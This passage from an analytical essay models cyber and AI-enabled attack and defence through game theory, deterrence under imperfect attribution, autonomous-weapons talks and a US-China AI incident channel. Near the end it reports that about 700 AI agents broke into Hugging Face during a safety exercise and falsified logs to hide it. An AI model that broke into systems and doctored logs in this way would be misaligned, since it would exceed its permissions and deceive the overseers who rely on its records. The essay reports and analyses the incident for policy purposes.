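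where H is how much AI strengthens the attack and D is the effective strength of the defender's AI.

Suppose an attack has a 20% chance of success, or odds of one to four, when neither side uses AI. Defensive AI with D = 3 cuts the chance to about 6%. If the attacker then gets AI with H = 2, the chance rises to 11%, or to 17% if the attacker's AI also halves D. The defender is still better off than if only the attacker had AI, when the chance would be 33%.

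A defender's first investments can give the attacker a new reason to invest, because there is now a defence to weaken. Bono finds that in some cases the attacker spends more against a moderate defence than against a weak or a strong one, because a strong defence makes further attack unprofitable. Under certain conditions, mainly that attackers can't erode the defence too quickly, the race has at most one outcome in which both sides keep investing.

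Bono mainly proposes connecting what a defender learns in different places. If a team with fixed capacity watches ten systems separately, each gets a tenth of the protection it would have alone. If warnings from one system are just as useful for protecting the others, every system gets the full amount. If they are half as useful elsewhere, each system gets 55% of that amount.

In the example where the attacker does not yet have AI, each of the ten systems has a 6% chance of being breached with full sharing of warnings, compared with 16% without sharing. Bono concludes that full sharing can cancel the attacker's advantage from having more systems to probe. This is true of how much an extra unit of spending achieves on each side, but the attacker still has ten chances to succeed. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one breach is 45% with full sharing and 83% without it.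 Removing unneeded systems would therefore help even with full sharing.

Bono also argues that, when there are many defenders, companies would spend too much on private protection and contribute too little to shared warnings about new kinds of attack. A company that improves its own protection may only send the attacker to another company, whereas a shared warning protects everyone who receives it. Bono bases this argument on general economic reasoning and doesn't derive it from a model with many defenders. The article is theoretical and has no data on how quickly attackers erode defensive AI.

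### Experiments on attack and defence

In the basic hawk-dove game, both players have the same options and motives, but many real conflicts are less symmetrical. In *Revisiting the form and function of conflict*, De Dreu and Gross (2019) note that in more than two-thirds of about 2,000 militarised disputes between states since 1816, one state wanted change and the other didn't. They argue that such conflicts need a game in which one side can only gain by attacking and the other can only protect what it has.

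De Dreu, Pliskin and colleagues describe the contest used in many of these experiments in *Political games of attack and defence* (2021). An attacker and a defender each start with the same sum, often 10 units, and secretly decide how much to spend. Neither gets that money back. If the attacker spends more than the defender, it takes everything the defender has left. Otherwise, including after a tie, both keep what they didn't spend. For example, if the attacker spends 4 and the defender 3, the attacker finishes with 13 and the defender with nothing. If the defender also spends 4, both finish with 6.

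Each side wants to outguess the other, so neither has a single best choice. In equilibrium, the attacker spends nothing in more than a third of contests and otherwise tends to attack strongly, because a weak attack will probably fail. The defender seldom risks spending nothing. If each side has 10 units, neither should ever spend more than 6.

People in the experiments often spent more than that. As predicted, they attacked less often than they defended and spent less on attack. Attackers won about 30% of the time, close to the theoretical rate. Yet the contests destroyed about 40% of the wealth that the two sides could have kept by not fighting.

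So a defence can stop most attacks without restoring the benefits of sharing. Defenders had to spend in every round because they couldn't know whether an attack was coming, and the table at the start of this section leaves out that cost. Attacking was also still tempting at a 30% success rate, because a successful attacker took everything the defender hadn't spent.

*How defense rhetoric escalates intergroup conflict* reports an experimental version with groups. When leaders had to describe their position truthfully, members of attacking groups contributed less than defenders and more often contributed nothing. Defenders kept their resources in about 75% of rounds. This fits the argument that people unite more easily to defend than to attack, but software agents controlled by one attacker wouldn't have the same difficulty uniting.

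The experiments give little evidence about what happens when attack gets cheaper, because one unit of attack always cost as much as one unit of defence. De Dreu and colleagues calculated that the attacker's chance of winning hardly changes as its starting sum rises from a third less than the defender's to two-thirds more. But a richer attacker still pays the full price for each unit, while an attacker with cheaper tools could buy the same attack and keep more of its money. The 30% figure may therefore not hold for automated attacks.

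### When a defence frightens the other side

A defence can also change how its owner behaves. Shelters or missile defences reduce the damage a country expects from war. Baliga and Sjöström find in their bargaining game that this can make the country less willing to concede, which discourages others from challenging it, or more willing to make challenges of its own. The effect depends mainly on how costly conflict was before.

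If conflict is so damaging that the country would give up everything when challenged, a small improvement in its defences won't change that. But the country will have less to fear from a fight when both sides challenge, so it will challenge more often. If conflict does little enough damage that the country would already insist on keeping something, better defences let it insist on keeping more, which leaves the rival with less to gain from a challenge.

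The table calculates three cases using the formulas. Losing everything lowers either side's payoff by 0.75, taking everything raises it by 0.25, and launch costs are uniformly distributed from −0.2 to 0.8. The two sides start equal, and then only A improves its defences.

| First-mover advantage θ | A's conflict cost φ | A challenges | B challenges | Chance of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 → 0.45 | 33% → 39% | 33% → 31% | 11.1% → 12.2% |
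| 0.1 | 0.3 → 0.15 | 37% → 38% | 37% → 34% | 13.9% → 12.9% |
| 0.45 | 0.2 → 0.1 | 47% → 52% | 47% → 48% | 22.4% → 24.8% |

Only the defence in the second row is stabilising, because A concedes less and this lowers the risk of conflict. In the first row, A becomes bolder and B becomes more cautious, but the risk rises on balance. In the third, the first-mover advantage is so large that B responds to a bolder A by challenging more often too.

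In the first two cases, A has a strategic reason to invest, because B challenges less. So a government may want a defence that raises the risk of war. Baliga and Sjöström apply this to President Reagan's plan to shield the United States from Soviet missiles. If the Cold War was a series of games of chicken, the shield would have helped the United States by making the Soviet Union back down more often.

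They add that a very effective missile shield could turn a game of chicken into a spiral of fear, in which reassurance works better than threats. A defence that mainly reduced the advantage of moving first would have the opposite effect.

In *Defensive Weapons and Defensive Alliances*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2008) give a similar warning based on a different argument. In their model, two countries choose each period whether to attack, and any attack leads to permanent conflict. Peace lasts only if each country values it more than a surprise attack followed by that conflict. A defensive weapon makes the conflict less painful for its owner, so the threat of conflict deters the owner less.

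Suppose a surprise attack brings 20 at once, each later period of fighting brings 2, and both countries value each period half as much as the one before. Peace then lasts only if it is worth at least 11 per period. If one country gets a defence that raises what it gains from later fighting to 4 per period, it will keep the peace only if peace is worth at least 12. If the countries instead value each period 90% as much as the one before, the defence raises this minimum from 3.8 to 5.6. Peace is therefore easier to keep when countries are more patient, but a one-sided defence then raises the minimum by more.

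The result can reverse if each country is slightly unsure how the other sees the situation, because it may then attack out of fear. A defence that protects the victim of a surprise attack reduces that fear. In this example, suppose being the victim is worth 8 less than fighting from the start, and the defence reduces an enemy's gain from striking first by 1. The defence stabilises peace only if it helps the victim of a surprise attack by more than 3.25 in the first period, compared with 2 in ordinary fighting. If the countries value each period 70% as much as the one before, the 3.25 threshold rises to 6.25. At 80% or more, no defence that fits the model's assumptions is enough. The threshold rises because the reassurance matters only in the period of the surprise attack, while the protection from retaliation lasts as long as the fighting does.

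Whether a defence helps keep the peace therefore depends on whom it protects and when. A warning system that saves forces from a surprise attack, but does little for a country that attacks first, is more likely to keep the peace than a shield that works equally well either way. Hardened computer networks are closer to the shield, since they also protect a government that has attacked someone else. A fix for software that both sides use protects both of them. It makes retaliation less harmful to an attacker, but it also reduces what the attacker can gain by striking first. In the example with a requirement of 11, giving both countries the defence makes peace easier to keep if it cuts the gain from a first strike by more than 2.

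Even a defence that favours neither side may not help if it is too weak. In the U-shaped model of Bressler and colleagues, making very easy conquest only somewhat harder could move countries into the middle range, where they are worst off.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest a defensive alliance, in which an ally promises to help only if its partner suffers an unprovoked attack. The promise reduces the partner's fear without helping it in a war it starts. In their model with fear, such an alliance always makes peace easier to sustain. But if the ally can't tell who attacked first, it may help an aggressor, and the alliance then has the same drawback as a defensive weapon, which protects aggressors as well as victims. This is a serious problem for cyber attacks, where a victim may not know who attacked it.

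## Retaliation, ownership conventions and agreements

A victim who can't make an attack fail may still be able to deter it by threatening to retaliate. The extended game represents this threat as expected retaliation, r, which is the punishment multiplied by its probability. Full sharing requires 2(k + r) to be at least sV, so with V = 10, s = 0.8 and k = 0.5, r must be at least 3.5.

### How much punishment sharing needs

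Too little punishment can be worse than none. The table sets C = 5 and leaves out what the victim spends on punishing.

| Expected retaliation r | Hawk share | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 60% | 2.6 |
| 3 | 20% | 4.2 |
| 3.5 | 0% | 5.0 |

Everyone still attacks when r is 1, so punishment at that level only adds to the damage. Each unit of r above 1 lowers the hawk share by 40 percentage points.

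The punishment required rises as the chance of identifying the attacker falls. A victim who always finds the culprit needs to impose a loss of 3.5. If the chance is 50%, the loss must be 7, and at 10% it must be 35, which is three and a half times the value of the resource. At 1% it must be 350. If the heaviest punishment a victim can inflict is 50, no threat can restore full sharing once the chance of identification falls below 7%.

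Recovering the stolen goods adds little deterrence when retaliation is unlikely, because the attacker nearly always keeps the gain. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026), which studies how a coalition's voting rule affects its threats, finds that an attack pays if the chance of retaliation is below B/(B + F), where B is the attacker's benefit and F is the cost of being punished. This formula implies that retaliation also cancels the benefit. With a benefit of 3.5 and a 50% chance of retaliation, the punishment needed to deter an attack is 3.5, compared with 7 if the attacker kept the goods. At a 10% chance, it is 31.5 compared with 35.

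Attackers who share automated tools can be harder to tell apart, as with Artex, but Lohn notes that AI could also help investigators by searching large amounts of evidence. Even a known culprit may go unpunished, as the milder reactions to lost drones suggest.

### When the attacker's identity is uncertain

Heavier punishment also does more harm when it falls on the wrong party. In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) model this problem with one defender and several possible attackers, at most one of whom gets an opportunity to attack. The defender then sees evidence, such as a server's location or the code's style, and decides whether to retaliate and against whom. It may miss an attack, blame the wrong attacker or react to an attack that never happened.

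A defender gains y by punishing the guilty party and loses 1 − y by punishing an innocent one, so it retaliates when the probability of guilt exceeds 1 − y. If y is 0.25, the defender must be more than 75% sure of guilt. An attacker loses 1 if it is punished, so it attacks when its gain exceeds the amount by which attacking raises its chance of punishment. A country that expects to be blamed anyway therefore has less reason to hold back.

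Each attacker's behaviour affects whom the defender suspects, and so how much the other attackers risk. Suppose the evidence can't distinguish A from B, and the defender retaliates only if it is more than 70% sure who attacked. If A attacks three times as often as B, any detected attack is 75% likely to be A's, so the defender punishes A and B can attack freely. As B attacks more often, the defender becomes less certain that A is responsible, so A has less to fear too. Deterring one rival at a time therefore works poorly, because each rival's restraint depends on how suspicious the others look.

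Baliga and colleagues illustrate this with the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence attacked the opening ceremony's computers through North Korean internet addresses. North Korea was a plausible suspect because it had already hacked Sony Pictures. In the model, an attacker who can imitate other countries tends to choose one that is aggressive and easy to identify, because evidence pointing to that country is the most convincing. The case fits the mechanism but can't show whether Russia would have refrained from attacking without another country to imitate.

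Better detection can weaken deterrence if the newly detected attacks are hard to attribute. In a hypothetical example from the article, Iran is the defender, and Israel and Saudi Arabia are equally likely to get an opportunity to attack. Iran detects two thirds of each country's attacks. All the detected Israeli attacks look Israeli, but so do half of the detected Saudi attacks. The other half are unmistakably Saudi. Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. In equilibrium, Israel uses 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia uses 50%. An attack that looks Israeli is then 76% likely to be Israeli, just enough for Iran to retaliate.

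Now suppose Iran starts to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but those attacks look Saudi. If nobody changed their behaviour, an attack that looked Saudi would be only 38% likely to be Saudi, so Iran would stop retaliating for such attacks. Saudi Arabia would then attack at every opportunity. That would lower the chance that an Israeli-looking attack was Israeli to 62%, and Iran would stop retaliating for those too. Israel and Saudi Arabia would end up attacking whenever they could, even though Iran would detect every Israeli attack and miss no more Saudi attacks than before.

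More certain evidence can also backfire, even with a single suspect. In another example, suspicious traffic from North Korean servers follows 75% of North Korean attacks but also appears 25% of the time when there is no attack. The United States retaliates if it is at least 50% sure, and in equilibrium North Korea attacks 25% of the time. American investigators then learn to recognise a piece of code that only North Korea uses and find it in a quarter of attacks. Suspicious traffic without the code is now weaker evidence of an attack, so the United States becomes less willing to act on it, and the attack rate rises to 33%. This result relies on both sides adjusting until they are indifferent, as in Tsebelis's speeding game, but the example with two attackers doesn't.

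Other improvements always strengthen deterrence in the model. Fewer false alarms make every warning more believable. Detecting more attacks helps if the defender can identify who made them, or if the new detections are as easy to attribute as the old ones. But if the defender wouldn't have punished the real attacker anyway, it is better off missing the attack than letting it confuse the evidence against others. In 1998, the US Department of Defense traced intrusions to Abu Dhabi, blamed Iraq and sent a strike team. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. A mistake like that can make a government hesitate the next time evidence points to Iraq.

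A defender can do better by committing in advance to a rule for retaliation. After an attack, it weighs only the benefit of punishing the guilty against the risk of punishing the innocent, because it can no longer prevent that attack. When it sets a rule beforehand, it can also consider the attacks the rule will prevent. Baliga and colleagues prove that the best such rule makes every attacker attack less often. Under this rule, the defender retaliates more after some kinds of evidence but may retaliate less after others, because a larger share of ambiguous warnings will be false alarms once attacks become rarer. In the short policy article *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2019) therefore recommend aggressive retaliation when the origin of an attack is clear and forbearance when it isn't.

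The best rule also concentrates on the attackers that are easiest to deter, who needn't be the most aggressive. A small increase in r may deter a country that is nearly indifferent about attacking, but threats do little against one that will attack whatever happens.

In the model, giving the defender a more destructive way to retaliate always strengthens deterrence, but adding a milder option can weaken it, because a defender who is unsure of the culprit may be tempted to use that option instead of the stronger one. The game ends after one round of retaliation, so it leaves out the important danger that the punished country strikes back. It also assumes that attackers know how good the defender's detection is and what the defender can do to them. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) relaxes part of this last assumption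 by letting the defender send signals about its ability to retaliate. In some equilibria, signalling deters the attacker even though the defender can't prove what it claims.

### Respect for ownership

Ownership can prevent fights without punishment afterwards. In the strategy Maynard Smith called "bourgeois", a player plays hawk when it owns the resource and dove when it is the intruder. If everyone follows this strategy, the intruder always yields and nobody fights.

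Suppose each player is the owner in half of its encounters. Two bourgeois players never fight, so each gets V as owner and 0 as intruder, for an average of V/2. A hawk among bourgeois players also gets V as owner, but as intruder it attacks an owner who fights back, which is worth (V − C)/2. Its average payoff is

V/2 + (V − C)/4.

A hawk does worse than the bourgeois players around it only if C is greater than V, so the convention fails at the same point where the hawk share in the mixed equilibrium reaches 100%. Doves can't invade at any C, because a dove among bourgeois players shares when it owns the resource and yields when it doesn't, for an average of V/4.

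With V = 10 and C = 20, players average 2.5 in the mixed equilibrium and 5 under the convention. At C = 12, they average 0.8 and 5. The convention therefore raises payoffs most just before it collapses. Because nobody fights under the convention, the collapse comes without a rise in violence beforehand as a warning that C is approaching V.

Punishing intruders can move the threshold. Keep the basic payoffs, but let an intruder who attacks also bear a launch cost and expected retaliation. Attacking an owner is then worth (V − C)/2 − (k + r), so the convention holds as long as

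C ≥ V − 2(k + r).

With k = 0.5 and r = 2, the ownership convention survives until C falls below 5 instead of 10. An expected retaliation of 2 would leave 60% of players attacking in the table above, but it can prevent attacks here because the owner's resistance also deters them.

The ownership convention requires both sides to agree on who the owner is. If two governments each regard an island as their own, following the convention leads both to fight. The owner must also notice the intruder, and may not notice someone who quietly copies files. The same algebra also supports the opposite convention, in which owners yield and intruders attack.

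### When the same players meet again

Once C is below V, neither the mixed equilibrium nor the ownership convention prevents universal attack in a single encounter. Players who expect to meet again have another reason for restraint. Suppose two players share in every round until one attacks, after which both always attack. Let δ be the weight each player gives to the next round compared with the present one. It is lower if the player is impatient or the relationship may end.

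An attacker gets V instead of V/2 once, a gain of V/2. In each later round it gets (V − C)/2 instead of V/2, a loss of C/2. The later losses have a combined weight of δ + δ² + δ³ and so on, which adds up to δ/(1 − δ). Sharing therefore holds if

δ/(1 − δ) × C/2 ≥ V/2, or equivalently δ ≥ V/(V + C).

With V = 10, the weight on the next round, δ, must be at least 0.67 when C = 5 and 0.91 when C = 1. If δ is the chance that the players will meet again, they must expect at least two further rounds when C = 5 and ten when C = 1. A lower C weakens the threat because the punishment is fighting. At C = 0, permanent conflict is no worse on average than sharing, so even very patient players have nothing to lose by attacking.

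A permanent breakdown is also a dangerous response to a misunderstanding. Players can instead fight for a fixed number of rounds and then return to sharing. At a weight of 0.95, three rounds of fighting are enough to deter attack when C = 5, but it takes fifteen when C = 1. So as C falls, the punishment has to last longer, and both sides lose more rounds of sharing after a false accusation.

The arrangement fails against anonymous attackers because their victims don't know whom to stop sharing with. If a victim identifies the attacker with probability a, and an unidentified attack changes nothing, the condition becomes δ ≥ V/(V + aC). At a = 10%, the required δ rises to 0.95 for C = 5 and 0.99 for C = 1. An attacker who can return under a new identity has even less to lose, because the victim will treat them as a stranger.

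Victims could respond to an anonymous attack by ending cooperation with everyone, but this would make peace extremely fragile in a large group. If each of 1,000 players has a one-in-a-thousand chance of attacking in a given round, through error or malice, the chance of at least one attack is 63%. Repeated interaction is therefore more useful between two governments that can recognise each other's actions than among strangers on the internet. Hardening and quick repair can still help there because they don't depend on knowing who the attacker is.

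### Rules for autonomous weapons

Governments can also try to agree not to use the cheapest forms of attack. The main negotiations in 2026 concerned autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person intervening. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that a drone whose operator makes every decision to attack isn't an autonomous weapon, and that some autonomous weapons don't use AI.

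The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that already covers mines and blinding lasers, met in Geneva in November. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) had called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. According to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention requires the consent of all 128 parties. Under the compromise reported in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), a group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

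The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome. It wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. It pointed out that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN resolution the month before. Some observers think supporters should prepare for talks outside the convention, where no single state could block a treaty. But such a treaty wouldn't bind the large arms producers unless they chose to join.

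Rules like these would mainly raise the launch cost, k. If a person must approve every strike, an attacker who wants to hit a thousand targets needs enough trained people to choose them. The rules could also lower the success chance, s, because a remotely operated drone usually needs a radio link that the defender can try to jam. They would leave C almost unchanged, since the operator of a lawful drone can still sit far from the fighting. Expected retaliation might rise a little if someone could always be held responsible for a strike.

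A limit on the number of drones would affect s more directly. In the earlier example of a defender who could engage 20 drones at once, capping the attacker at 20 would cut its average from 22 hits to two and raise the cost per hit from about $91,000 to $500,000. The Red Cross's proposals concern how a weapon chooses its targets and how states may use it, so they wouldn't by themselves prevent an attack by thousands of remotely operated drones.

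Compliance would be difficult to check because a permitted drone and a prohibited one may differ only in their software, which the owner can change after an inspection. Anews notes that public information doesn't always show how far people were involved in a particular attack. States could agree to keep sealed records of who approved each strike and open them after a disputed one, or to let inspectors test what a weapon does when it loses contact with its operator. The records would be weak evidence if the accused state could alter them. A cap on numbers would be easier to verify for large weapons made in a few known factories than for small drones that many workshops can assemble.

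If one side cheats undetected, only the other side's launch cost stays high. In the earlier example, the side with the high launch cost averaged 1 while its rival averaged 8.5. A government that fears this outcome may refuse to sign an agreement, even if it would prefer that nobody had the weapon.

The United States and China reached a looser understanding in the same month. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the US government's term for AI.) Udinmwen (2026) adds in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the commitment would work.

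If both sides kept the agreement, human approval would slow an attack and could reduce the first-mover advantage. But Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to make decisions faster than their opponents. Liao also warned that, without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. An officer who approves every recommendation within seconds would satisfy the wording of the agreement without slowing the attack, and an outside observer could hardly distinguish this from careful review.

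### The US-China incident channel

Another agreement deals with attacks that nobody ordered. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China said they would set up a communication channel for AI incidents and begin a regular dialogue on AI. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House's account, which gives few details of how the channel would operate. The two governments also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

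The channel would mainly affect retaliation, because it could stop one side from punishing the other for an accident. It wouldn't change k, s or C. Fewer false alarms would also strengthen deterrence, as in the model of Baliga and colleagues. In the repeated game, an explanation could prevent many rounds of pointless fighting if both sides believe it.

VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes a recent accident of the kind a government might need to explain, in which nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it. If such agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, China might reasonably suspect an American attack. Because agents can falsify logs, a government investigating its own side's accident probably couldn't trust their records without checking them.

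Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that unauthorised access by an autonomous agent was a likely trigger for a notification. Both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to require notification. The United States has taken a small step in that direction. Six companies have agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to introduce controls that keep their models from accessing systems in unexpected ways, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Auditors and internal controls could help a company notice an incident, but someone would still have to report it to the government.

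Each side could partly check the other's honesty by comparing the notices it received with the intrusions it found on its own networks. If China traced a break-in to an American company's agent and had received no notice, it would have reason to doubt the channel. But neither side would know if the other failed to report an accident that stayed inside a laboratory. A government could also order an attack and then report it as an accident. If the victim accepted such excuses too readily, the channel would lower expected retaliation, r, for deliberate attacks. The victim could ask for technical evidence or compensation first, but Triolo noted that the channel's durability would depend on how it protected sensitive information.

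By early December, neither government had announced that the channel was working, according to Hà Nội Mới's *MI6 đề xuất lập đường dây nóng về AI với Trung Quốc*. *UK MI6 spy chief warns of AI peril* (2026) reports that on 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of the British intelligence service MI6, called for crisis hotlines and incident reporting between the West and China.

An older arrangement suggests that the channel might fail when the two governments most need it. In 1998, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on preventing accidents at sea and in the air. UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda* notes that meetings stopped in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and didn't resume until April 2024. Periodic meetings are easier to cancel than an emergency line, which takes little to keep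 open, but a government that wants to show its anger may still decide not to answer the line.
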